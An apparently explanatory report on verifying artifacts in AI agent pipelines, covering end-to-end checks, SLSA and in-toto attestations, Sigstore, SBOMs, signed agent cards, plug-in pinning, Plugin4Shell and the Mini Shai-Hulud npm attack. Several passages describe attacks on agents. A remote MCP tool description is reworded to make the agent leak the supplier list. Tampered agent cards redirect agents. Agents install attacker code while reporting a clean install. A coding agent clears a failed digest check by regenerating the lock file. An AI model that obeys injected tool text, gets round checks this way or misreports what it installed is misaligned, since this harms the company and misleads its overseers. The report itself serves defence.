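Even when checking is worthwhile, a company may not need to do it at every handoff. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes the classic case for relying on a check at the end. Its example is moving a file from a disk on computer A to a disk on computer B. The disk might return wrong data, the software might make a copying mistake, the network might lose or alter part of the file, or either computer might crash. Engineers could add safeguards against each of these, but they would struggle to cover everything,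 especially bugs in software somebody else wrote.

A simpler approach is to let the transfer finish, read the copy back from B's disk, and compare its checksum (a number calculated from the file's contents) with the original's. If the two differ, the program restarts the transfer. This catches damage from every stage, including stages that nobody thought to protect. A perfectly reliable network would reduce retries, but the final comparison would still be necessary.

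M.I.T. had learned this from experience. One of its systems connected several local networks through gateways and verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway to the next. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but the checksums did not protect data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The programmers repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through it, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printed listings. The checksums had worked as designed, but nobody had compared the final files with the originals.

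An agent pipeline can have the same kind of gap. The cleaning agent may receive exactly what the collecting agent sent, and the coding agent exactly what the cleaning agent sent, even though the cleaning agent changed the currency label from euros to dollars without converting the amounts. Comparing prices in the finished report with those on the suppliers' websites would reveal the error.

The argument is weaker for agents than for file transfers, though. A transferred file should be identical to the original, so one checksum is enough to verify it. Agents are supposed to change what they receive, so the final report's checksum won't match that of the price records. The end check has to trace conclusions back to their sources, which is why Singh and Pawar's number-matching program found fewer errors in final reports than in the first agent's output.

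Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and they accept early checks that improve performance. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, and a file of 500 messages less than 1% of the time. Resending the whole file after every failure would take far too long, so it is better to catch lost messages along the way. Long agent pipelines have a similar problem, because restarting ten steps takes much more work than repeating one.

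In *Maat*, early halts cut spending on model calls by 17% to 53% in four of the six workflows and barely changed it in the other two, counting only halts that Elina could link to a real defect. These figures somewhat overstate the savings, because a halted run produces no invoice or insurance decision, and the company still has to pay to finish the work.

Irreversible actions are a stronger reason to check early. The end-to-end method depends on retrying, but a retry cannot recover a password that a malicious package has already sent to an attacker, or money that an agent has already paid out. The agent has to check before it acts, even if another check follows at the end. An agent that installs packages has to check them before installation, because a package can run code while it is being installed.

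In other cases, waiting for a perfect input does more harm than accepting a flawed one. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of a live phone call over a network. Resending damaged pieces of sound would delay the conversation, and a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. With a recorded message, the delay matters much less and the listener has nobody to ask, so checking for damage and resending becomes worthwhile. By the same reasoning, checking inputs matters less for an agent summarizing news for someone who can ask follow-up questions than for one writing entries in a permanent ledger.

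Trust also matters. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, treats it as an important criterion for deciding whether to perform a function locally or end to end. The coding agent may reasonably rely on a check the cleaning agent has already run if both belong to the same company, but the company has more reason to run the check itself when an outside contractor operates the cleaning agent.

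Intermediate checks can also locate a fault that an end check only detects. M.I.T.'s programmers would have learned from a failed comparison at the end that a file was damaged, but not which machine had damaged it. If each gateway had recorded a checksum of the whole file on arrival and another on departure, the two checksums would have differed at the faulty gateway. A pipeline can do the same with little extra work by recording digests at every handoff and examining them only when the final check fails.

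## How software, models and agents declare where they came from

A checkpoint can compare an artifact with its declaration only if the declaration exists in a machine-readable format. Software developers have several such formats, and some companies are extending them to AI models and agents. One of the most general comes from in-toto, an open-source project for recording how people and programs make software.

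### An attestation, field by field

According to the documentation of DevGuard, a software security tool, an in-toto attestation has two layers: a statement about one or more artifacts, and an envelope that carries the signature.

Suppose the coding agent in the price-report pipeline wants to install version 2.4.1 of an imaginary package called pricetable. A shortened statement might look like this, with descriptions in angle brackets where a real one has long addresses:

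```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "pkg:npm/pricetable@2.4.1",
    "digest": { "sha512": "9f2c...41d0" }
  }],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA provenance, version 1>",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "<GitHub Actions workflow>",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "<pricetable's repository on GitHub>",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v2.4.1"
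      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "<the same repository, at that tag>",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "7c1e...a90b" }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "<GitHub-hosted build machine>" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `_type` field gives the version of the statement format. The `subject` field lists the artifacts the statement covers, each with a digest and an optional name. The name here takes its form from a real statement in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023).

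Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, programs match an artifact to a statement purely by digest, so the statement still applies if someone renames the pricetable file, but not if they change one byte. The receiver should also check the name in the statement, because an attacker could deliver an old version of pricetable with a known flaw, label it 2.4.1 and include the old version's genuine attestation. The digests would match, and only the version number in the statement would reveal the swap.

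A subject can also have several digests from different algorithms, and a match on any one is enough. The receiver has to decide beforehand which algorithms it accepts, or a match from an outdated algorithm will count.

The `predicateType` field identifies the kind of information in the `predicate` field. In the example, the predicate describes a build. Other types cover vulnerability scans or the results of a check, and a company can define its own. The collecting agent could use a custom type to declare how many price records a file holds and which websites they came from.

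Anyone could write such a statement, so it needs a signed envelope. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows the envelope's three fields. The payload is the statement in Base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse. Programs use the payload type to determine how to read the payload. The last field holds one or more signatures, each with an ID that helps the receiver find the right key. One attestation usually covers one step, but in-toto also has layouts that link several steps.

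### Where and how someone built a package

The predicate in the example follows the provenance format of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a set of industry guidelines for protecting software on its way from programmer to user. The predicate's build definition describes what went into the build, and its run details record where and when the build ran.

The external parameters are values that someone outside the build platform chose, such as the repository to build from. SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires the receiver to check them. Suppose an attacker copies pricetable's code to another repository, adds malware and builds the result on GitHub's machines. GitHub's provenance would be genuine and accurate, but it would list a different repository from the one the receiver expected. A receiver that checked only that a valid attestation existed would accept the package.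 SLSA also advises receivers to reject external parameters they don't recognize. It advises build platforms to keep the number of these parameters small, because the receiver has to know what to expect for each one.

The resolved dependencies are what the build fetched. In the example, they include the digest of the exact commit, which is a saved state of the source code. The digest is more reliable than the tag v2.4.1, a label that someone may be able to move to a different commit. SLSA requires only a best effort to make the list complete, so the package may contain a component that isn't on it.

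The builder ID identifies the build platform. Any signer could put any platform's name there, so the receiver should accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. For example, it should accept Google's signature on provenance for Google Cloud Build, but not GitHub's.

How much a receiver can rely on provenance depends on the build platform. SLSA's *Build* grades this in levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
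|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from a commit that is not in the official repository |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Changes during the build, including by insiders or people with stolen credentials |

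Provenance at L1 is trivial to forge. Forging it at L2 takes a deliberate attack, which may still be easy, while forging it at L3 requires exploiting a platform flaw that is beyond most attackers' abilities. According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, but after a May 2026 attack in which malicious npm packages carried valid attestations, several reports described the packages' provenance as L3.

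A build level also applies only to the artifact itself, not to its dependencies. If the coding agent builds its reporting program on an L3 platform, the program can still contain packages with no provenance.

### How the source code came about

Build provenance links a package to a commit, but that commit may contain malicious code. SLSA (2025) added a Source Track in version 1.2, released in November 2025, to cover how people write, review and manage source code. Tracks for build environments and dependencies are still in development.

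SLSA's *Source* defines four levels. At Level 1, a project uses version control. At Level 2, it preserves its full history, and the system that hosts the code issues provenance showing who made each change and when. At Level 3, that system continuously enforces the project's own rules, such as requiring every change to pass certain tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to approve each change to a protected branch.

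The track defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI agent's approval would not count toward the two. A project may exempt an automated program from review if no one acting alone can influence the program's identity or code. That condition fits a simple import script better than a coding agent, because the text an agent reads can change its behavior without changing its code.

A source level applies only from the revision where a project adopts it, so a package from a Level 4 repository may contain old code that only one person has seen.

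SLSA lets each hosting system choose the format of its source provenance, which makes the provenance hard for outsiders to read. The hosting system must therefore also issue a Verification Summary Attestation (VSA), which uses the same format everywhere.

A VSA is the signed result of a check that somebody else has done. As SLSA describes it, a verifier compares an artifact and its attestations with a policy, then signs a statement giving the verdict, the time, the policy and the levels the artifact reached. VSAs can cover packages and source code. In the price-report pipeline, the company's security team could verify pricetable and all its dependencies once, and the coding agent would then check a single VSA. A supplier can also issue a VSA without revealing confidential details of its build process.

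The agent would still have to confirm that it trusts the verifier and that the VSA covers the right file and policy. It would also have to distinguish an empty dependency count, which means the artifact has no dependencies, from a missing one, which means the verifier makes no claim about them.

### Signing with a temporary key

Traditional signatures require a developer to protect a secret key for years and the receiver to find the matching public key somewhere more trustworthy than the folder that holds the code. Sigstore, a free signing service whose contributors include Google, Red Hat and GitHub, replaces the long-lived key with an identity, such as an email address or a particular build workflow (the script that runs a build).

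Sigstore's *Overview* explains the process. For pricetable, it would work like this:

1. The build workflow creates a new pair of keys, one secret and one public.
2. It sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with a token from GitHub that identifies the workflow.
3. Fulcio verifies the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow.
4. The workflow signs the package and discards the secret key.
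5. The package's digest, the signature and the certificate go into Rekor, a public log whose entries nobody can change.

The certificate is valid for only 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, so it will have expired long before most people install the package. They can still verify the signature, because the log's signed timestamp shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

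A program can verify the signature, the certificate and the log entry without any information about pricetable. But anyone can get a valid Sigstore certificate for their own repository, so the program also has to compare the identity in the certificate with the one that should have signed, and somebody has to supply that expected identity.

The expected identity can also be too narrow, because a certificate for a build workflow names the Git branch or tag as well as the repository. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared the full identities on successive releases and found that 75.8% of packages with at least two Sigstore-style signatures would have triggered an alert, largely because the branch or tag had changed. A company would usually do better to specify the repository and workflow and let the tag change.

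If someone steals a developer's account, Fulcio will issue the thief a valid certificate. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes a public log of every certificate, where the developer could notice one they never requested. However, Sigstore's *Security model* makes developers responsible for watching that log. If nobody does, the theft can go unnoticed, and even a developer who watches may find the certificate only after agents have installed a package the thief signed.

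### What an SBOM can and cannot show

An SBOM for the finished reporting program would list pricetable 2.4.1 and the other packages it contains. If someone later discovers a vulnerability in that version, the company can search its SBOMs to find every program that includes it. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP.

SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on food, and its own guidelines to the safety rules that make the label credible. Like a label, an SBOM can't prove its own accuracy. The tool that produced it may have missed a component, or the program may contain an altered copy of pricetable with the usual name and version number. Signing the SBOM would not fix either problem.

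An SBOM also does not prove which registry a package came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of a company that keeps an internal package, @acme/utils, on a private registry. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry, the company's build system may pick the attacker's version. In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated this attack, known as dependency confusion, against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organizations.

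McCann points out that SLSA and Sigstore don't record which registry a package comes from. If a developer uploads one signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical. McCann proposes that every registry sign what it distributes and that installers reject packages from the wrong registry. None of the eight package systems McCann compares requires signatures from both publisher and registry and enforces that requirement at installation.

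Provenance can also stop dependency confusion because, according to SLSA, an impostor can't produce provenance from a source repository it doesn't control. But the company's installer has to require provenance from the right repository, and somebody can misconfigure that requirement, just like the registry settings that McCann criticizes.

### Models and AI systems

An AI model with downloadable weights is a set of large files, so similar methods work. The signer computes a digest for each file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. A receiver can then detect a changed or missing file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a tool for signing models this way.

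A developer's signature on a model covers only the exact files that were signed. Many people download models that third parties have compressed to run on smaller computers. The original signature doesn't cover these versions, so whoever compressed the model would have to sign the new files and declare the original model. A signature also doesn't show what data the model was trained on or how it behaves. A provenance statement could treat training as a build and list the datasets by digest, but few receivers could afford to repeat the training to confirm it.

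People use the term "AI bill of materials" in two ways. It can mean an SBOM that lists an AI system's models and datasets along with its code, which both SPDX and CycloneDX support. The TODO Group, a network of corporate open-source offices, uses it for a record of how AI helped make a piece of software, including the model used, its instructions and the extent of human review. The group says the scope and terminology of such a record are still open questions.

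OpenFab, an experimental project, shows how the record might work. It turns a request in ordinary language into a specification with tests, writes the code, runs the tests and signs an attestation if they pass. A set number of people must then approve the change, and their approvals become part of the record. Because the same prompt may produce different code the second time, a receiver can't verify the code by generating it again. They can verify only that the file is unchanged and that the recorded process took place.

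Datasets and media files have standards of their own, such as C2PA for images and video.

### Agent cards

An agent can also describe itself in an agent card, a file that states what the agent is and what it can do. Other agents read the card before they work with that agent. If an outside contractor took over collecting prices, the company's agents might read the card for the contractor's agent to find out which kinds of data it can provide.

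Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a gap in how Rossoctl handled these cards. Red Hat engineers work on Rossoctl, an open-source system for managing agents on a company's servers. It already verified the identity of each running agent, but nothing tied the card it read to the build that produced the card. After the build, the card sat in a registry or a configuration file until Rossoctl read it. Someone who altered the card there could redirect the agent's traffic or add malicious tool descriptions, and the identity check would still succeed because it examined only the running program.

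The engineers added a second signature. The build workflow now signs the card through Sigstore and includes the repository and commit. When Rossoctl reads the card, it verifies the signature, compares the signer with the expected repository and workflow, and looks for the entry in Rekor. The separate runtime check confirms that the card matches the agent serving it.

Rossoctl's new check blocks a card whose Sigstore signature fails verification, but it accepts a card with no Sigstore signature, even in enforcement mode, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a signed card could therefore bypass the check by substituting an unsigned one. Accepting unsigned cards may be a reasonable compromise during a migration, but a company should at least refuse one from an agent whose earlier card was signed. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has a similar optional rule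 for packages.

Neither signature shows that an agent has the skills listed on its card. The contractor's agent might list currency conversion and still get the exchange rates wrong, even if both signatures are valid. Red Hat is addressing that problem in a separate project.

| Format | What it binds | Who signs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA build provenance | A file's digest to its source, build settings and build platform | The build platform, at L2 and above | Whether the source code is safe; possibly some dependencies |
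| SLSA source provenance | A commit to its authors, history and review rules | The system that hosts the code | How anyone built a package from the commit |
| VSA | An artifact's digest to a verdict under a particular policy | The verifier | The full evidence behind the verdict |
| Sigstore signature | A file's digest to an email address or workflow, at a known time | Whoever controls that identity | Whether that identity was the right one to sign |
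| SBOM | A piece of software to a list of its components | Usually the producer, if anyone | Whether the list is complete; which registry supplied each component |
| Model signature | A set of model files to a signer | The developer or distributor | Training data, behavior and converted copies |
| AI bill of materials | An AI system to its models and datasets, or software to AI's part in making it | No settled practice | Depends on the scope, which is still open |
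| Signed agent card | A card to the workflow that built it | The build workflow | Whether the agent can do what the card lists |

### How many projects publish these declarations

An agent can use these formats only if the package it wants comes with one, and most packages don't. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) surveyed npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems. Depending on the registry, only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had an attestation for their latest release, and 14.7% to 42.4% lacked a valid link to their source code.

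Santos-Grueiro reports much higher figures, finding provenance for 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages. The sample included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and a package counted if any one release had provenance. Registries contain many abandoned packages, which lower the figures in the survey by Solarin and colleagues but barely affect Santos-Grueiro's. An agent that installs mostly well-maintained packages will probably find provenance more often than Solarin and colleagues did, though not necessarily for the release it needs.

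Older kinds of signature are more common on some registries. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires a traditional signature on every file, and Santos-Grueiro found signing keys for 99% of the packages sampled there. Only 0.1% of the Maven Central releases had Sigstore-style signatures, compared with 5.9% on RubyGems.

Adoption will probably grow fastest where developers get attestations without extra work. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts uploads from a particular build workflow, so the developer doesn't have to store a password or token that could be stolen. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), PyPI introduced this first, in April 2023, and RubyGems, crates.io, npm and NuGet had followed by September 2025. Sigstore explains that PyPI projects produce attestations by default if they combine trusted publishing with the standard GitHub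 tool. PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of the year's file uploads.

An attestation may also be a sign of a well-run project. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from source and compare the results with the published files. Rebuilds succeeded more often for packages with attestations, but mostly because of how the projects that adopt attestations work, and less because of the information in them.

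Declarations are also rare in research software, where Shan found signed releases in only two of 30 projects. Simple statements of official channels were more common, appearing in six of the ten projects in a pilot study. Shan also compared the citation details that 117 projects had published in different places and found disagreements in 83.9% of the cases that could be compared. A checkpoint that halted on every such disagreement would stop a lot of harmless work.

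### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require more manufacturers to produce SBOMs, but that requirement does not apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that these duties apply to products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports.

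The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), and noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists the SBOM requirement among them. Products that reach the market before then will generally be exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterward. Manufacturers will not have to publish their SBOMs, so an agent that installs their software may never see one.

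## Verifying a package, model or plug-in step by step

When a package comes with a good declaration, the receiver can check it in eight steps. The comparisons come before installation. Most of them also need something to compare with, and somebody has to write that down before the package arrives. For pricetable 2.4.1, the imaginary package that the coding agent wants to install, the company's record might look like this:

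```
package:     pkg:npm/pricetable@2.4.1
registry:    <the public npm registry>
sha512:      9f2c...41d0
signer:      <the release workflow in pricetable's repository>
repository:  <pricetable's repository on GitHub>
ref:         refs/tags/v2.4.1
builder:     <GitHub-hosted build machine>
parameters:  repository and ref only
```

The digest here is a pin, a recorded digest or exact version that a later download must match. Package managers can keep the first three lines automatically in a lock file, which lists the exact packages a project uses. The other five lines are a policy that a person has to set, ideally someone who has looked at the package.

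1. Resolve the request to one exact file. "Install pricetable" could mean any version on any registry. This step catches misspelled and invented names, a package with the same name on the wrong registry, and a version that the company hasn't reviewed. The failure shows as an address or version that differs from the record, or as a package with no record at all.
2. Compute the digest from the bytes that the installer will use. The agent downloads the file once, computes its SHA-512 digest and keeps that copy. Copying the digest from the registry's page would show only what the registry claims to hold. If the download stopped early, the digest will be wrong, which shows up at step 3.
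3. Compare the digest with the pin. This catches any change to the file since the company recorded it, whether accidental or deliberate. The failure is easy to see because the two strings differ.
4. Verify the signature on the attestation. This catches a forged or edited attestation, and the verification program reports an error. If the record names a signer, a missing attestation is also a failure, since deleting a signature is much easier than forging one.
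5. Check that the signer is the expected one. This catches a genuine signature from the wrong party. The signature is valid, but the certificate contains a different repository or workflow from the one in the record.
6. Confirm that the attestation's subject contains the digest from step 2. The signature covers the statement, so a valid statement may describe some other file. If it does, no digest in the subject matches. The name and version should match too.
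7. Compare the source, builder and parameters with the policy. This catches a build from an unreviewed branch, on an unapproved machine or with an unexpected setting. The failure shows as a field that differs from the record or that the record doesn't mention.
8. Install the saved copy and confirm that the installed files came from it. If the installer goes back to the registry instead, it may fetch something that nobody has checked. A final comparison of the files or the version reveals the substitution.

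The exact version in step 1 should come from the company's record, because a model's own choice can be predictable. Tencent (2026) warns that attackers can study which dependencies a particular model tends to bring in, then exploit known flaws in those packages or poison them.

Steps 5 and 7 overlap for pricetable because its own workflow signs its releases. They check different things when a build platform signs for all its customers. Google's signature on a Cloud Build attestation would pass step 5 for any customer's package, so only step 7 would distinguish pricetable's repository from another customer's.

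The agent doesn't have to repeat every step at each installation. If the digest matches one that the company pinned after a full verification, the bytes are the same ones that passed, and steps 4 to 7 add little. Those steps become useful again if the company changes its policy or learns that an attacker has taken over a signer. A new version has a new digest and has to go through the whole procedure.

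The agent needs to run the same checks on pricetable's dependencies, since a pin on pricetable's own file doesn't cover them. Most of them probably have no attestation, so the agent has to skip steps 4 to 7 for those. A dependency's own pin will show that it hasn't changed since the company recorded it, but not whether the recorded copy was safe. Even a package that passes all eight steps can be malicious, as the Mini Shai-Hulud attack of May 2026 showed.

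An agent verifies an AI model in the same steps, except that one download may contain dozens of files. The agent should resolve the model to an exact commit, because a branch such as "main" can later point to a different one. It then computes a digest for every file, including the small configuration files, and rejects any file that the signed manifest doesn't list. Files in some older model formats can run code when a program opens them, so an extra file may be dangerous. At 500 megabytes a second, computing the digests for a 100-gigabyte model takes more than three minutes, so a company that loads the same model many times a day could check it once and then store it where no agent can change it.

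### Whose signature counts

A program that checks only whether a valid signature exists will accept a malicious copy of pricetable that an attacker built and signed in another repository. Anyone with a free GitHub account could produce such a copy. If the program also requires the signature to come from pricetable's release workflow, the attacker has to gain control of that workflow, which is much harder.

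The agent has to learn who the expected signer is from a source outside the package, because an attacker may have written anything inside it. A release that the company has already reviewed is a good source, and so is the project's official website if the agent didn't get the site's address from the package. For a new package, the agent may have nothing better than the registry's link to a source repository. That link is worth using, but whoever published the package may have chosen it.

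A carelessly worded rule can also let in the wrong repository. If the company accepts any repository address that begins with "github.com/acme", it will accept "github.com/acme-tools/pricetable", which belongs to whoever registered the name acme-tools. The rule should give the repository's full address.

Sometimes the signer changes for a good reason, such as a project moving to a new account. Step 5 will then fail, as it should, because a hijacked project could look the same. A person can confirm the move with the maintainers through another channel and then update the record.

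### Where the pin comes from

Many projects publish a checksum on the same page as the download. Checking the file against it catches a damaged download but proves little about tampering, because anyone who can replace the file can usually replace the checksum too. Pillar Security describes an attack on an Aqua Security repository in which the attacker used one access token to delete 97 releases, along with their checksums and SBOMs. Someone with the same access could probably have uploaded altered files and matching checksums instead. Users would have noticed the change if they had compared the files with digests saved earlier in their own repositories rather than with the checksums on the project's page.

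Whether two routes are separate depends on what the attacker controls. If the coding agent downloads pricetable from the company's internal mirror and gets the digest from npm, an attacker who controls only the mirror can't make an altered package match the digest. An attacker who has taken over the maintainer's npm account can publish a malicious new version, and npm will list a digest that matches it.

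The first download is harder to verify because nobody has recorded a pin yet. Some tools record the digest of whatever arrives first. This protects later downloads, but if the first file was malicious, the tool will keep accepting it and reject a clean replacement. Steps 4 to 7 therefore matter most on the first download.

If a comparison fails while a coding agent is trying to get a program working, the quickest solution may be to delete the lock file and generate a new one. The new file will contain the digest of whatever the registry now provides, so the error will disappear. The company should keep its record somewhere the agent can read but not edit.

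### Plug-ins and tools that change after approval

A plug-in gives an agent new abilities. It may contain skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks, and servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) introduces a shared format for bundling the two, which the company published that August with AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel.

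The manifest in this format has standard fields for the plug-in's name, version, author and repository, but none for a digest. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool puts the pin in the marketplace's catalog instead. That is a better place because a plug-in's author usually doesn't control the catalog. But the pin is optional, and agents can also install plug-ins without a marketplace. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plug-ins run outside any sandbox with all the user's permissions, and that reinstalling one fetches whatever is on its default branch at the time.

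A check at installation can't catch later changes. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot loads plug-ins in a local marketplace straight from their folder, so an edit takes effect in the next session. Plug-ins from the built-in marketplace update automatically when a session starts. The company therefore needs to record the digest of every file when a reviewer approves a plug-in, recompute the digests before each load, and block the plug-in if any file has been changed, added or removed. Plug-ins in the new format can store their working data in a separate folder, so ordinary use shouldn't set off the check.

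File digests don't cover tools that run elsewhere. A plug-in may contain only the address of a remote MCP server, which sends its tool definitions when the agent connects. A definition typically includes the tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model uses the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so new wording can change what the agent does. Suppose the company approves a tool described as "Converts an amount between currencies." A month later, the server's owner adds a sentence telling the agent to include the list of suppliers with every request. The tool still has the same name, and no file on the company's computers has changed.

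The harness can catch this by recording a digest of each complete definition at approval and comparing it with a new digest at every load. It should first put the definition into a fixed format, because a server may send the same fields in a different order and cause a false alarm. It should also save the approved text so a reviewer can see which words are new.

An approval that depends only on a name is unreliable. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November fix for an approval bug. If an MCP server had the same name as one of Copilot's built-in permission types, a user who approved the server's tools also approved Copilot's own requests of that type, such as shell commands.

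Behavior can change even when the definition doesn't. The owner of a remote server can replace the program it runs without changing the description. A local server has a similar weakness if its start command downloads the newest version of a package each time, but specifying an exact version and a digest would fix that.

Companies can also limit who supplies these tools. In November 2026, GitHub added a setting that makes Copilot accept skills, MCP servers and other additions only from plug-ins or centrally managed settings. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, the setting is off by default, and a second setting restricts which marketplaces can supply the plug-ins. Neither setting would detect changes to an approved plug-in.

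### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, researchers at the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four agents requested the commit a marketplace had pinned but never confirmed that the files they received came from it. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

Git, the program that fetches the code, can find a commit by its digest or by a name, such as a branch name. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that someone who controlled a plug-in's repository could create a branch that Git would fetch instead of the pinned commit. The agent would install the attacker's code but report a clean installation at the right commit. Gemini CLI had a slightly different version of the same flaw.

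The attacker needed control of the repository, but the attack worked even if the marketplace and its reviewers were honest. Repositories do change hands, and AIR says 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. It calls Plugin4Shell a "zero-click" attack because a victim who already had the plug-in didn't need to do anything.

AIR says that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but it sells products that it says were unaffected. Its claim probably overstates the practical danger, because AIR also reports that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit digests. For three of the four agents, the attack therefore required a plug-in hosted somewhere else. The attack on Gemini CLI didn't have that limit.

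A marketplace couldn't fully solve the problem because the agent itself fetches the code. Constantin describes the fix inside the agent as one line of code that looks up which commit the files came from and stops if that commit differs from the pinned one. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares AIR's account with the vendors' own pages, and Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0* (2026) gives the date of the Codex release.

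| Agent | Fixed version | What the vendor has done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0, released 29 July 2026 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry for such a check by 27 September |
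| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program and moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

It is still unclear whether Copilot has fixed the flaw. Its release notes for late November list several plug-in fixes but don't appear to include this one. Anthropic's notes also omitted its fix, so the omission doesn't prove that the flaw remains. Digital Matters also found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. A company that relies on CVE lists to find outdated software could therefore miss an old copy of Claude Code.

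Even a correct pin in these marketplaces protects users only if the agent compares it with what it received, because the pin itself only specifies what to request. GitHub's documentation describes installations pinned to a commit as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which holds only if the agent makes that comparison. A log that records only the requested commit doesn't show whether the agent installed the reviewed code or the attacker's.

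Users of an agent without a fix can still compare the digests of the installed files with those recorded during review, as long as they do this before the plug-in runs. The attacker's files would have different digests no matter which commit the agent reported.

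## Why a valid signature does not make an artifact safe

On 11 May 2026, as part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries. The packages carried valid attestations that named TanStack's real repository and release workflow. A coding agent that checked the signature, signer and source before installing one would have found nothing wrong. The attack worked because the attacker's code ran inside a legitimate build.

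### How the malware got into the build

TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to a proposed code change, which anyone with a GitHub account can submit. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built such proposals to measure their effect on package size. That build could write to the project's cache, a store of downloaded files that later builds reuse. The attacker's code put altered files there. Two minutes after the files were saved, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it.

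Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code on the build machine. That code searched the machine's memory for the short-lived token that proves the workflow's identity to npm, then used the token to publish packages directly. TanStack's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. Another merge started a second build, which published a second malicious version of each package.

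On any computer that installed one of these versions, a script collected keys for GitHub, npm and cloud services. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company says outside investigators found no evidence of tampering in the code it delivers to users.

Published counts of the spread differ mainly because they cover different periods. SLSA says the malware reached more than 170 packages. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, gives at least 169 as of 12 May and warns that the figure depends on who is counting. The technology news site VentureBeat reports larger totals from the security company Socket that include a second wave on 19 May.

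| What the count covers | Packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack only | 42 | 84 |
| First wave, as of 12 May | At least 169 | At least 373 |
| Second wave, 19 May | 323 | 639 |
| Whole campaign | 502 | 1,055 |

The two waves add up to at least 492 packages and 1,012 versions, so the figures are broadly compatible. Earlier attacks by the same group probably explain most of the difference.

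### What the attestations proved

Critics concluded that provenance had failed as a trust signal. VentureBeat described a gap that "turned the last automated trust signal in npm into camouflage." BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) compares provenance to the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is encrypted but also appears on phishing sites.

SLSA's maintainers replied that the build platform was at fault. TanStack's builds did not meet the isolation requirements of Build Level 3, which would have kept the altered files out of the release build's cache.

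The maintainers also conceded that provenance records what happened in a build, but not whether the producer intended the result. They wrote that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no policy on the resulting attestation can repair the damage.

SLSA's explanation of the cause is convincing, since the malware reached the release build through the shared cache. But it is a better defense of the specification than of the checks people actually run. npm's website puts a checkmark on packages with provenance, according to the JavaScript blog Adventures in Nodeland. An agent that looks only for that mark can't tell how well the builder was isolated.

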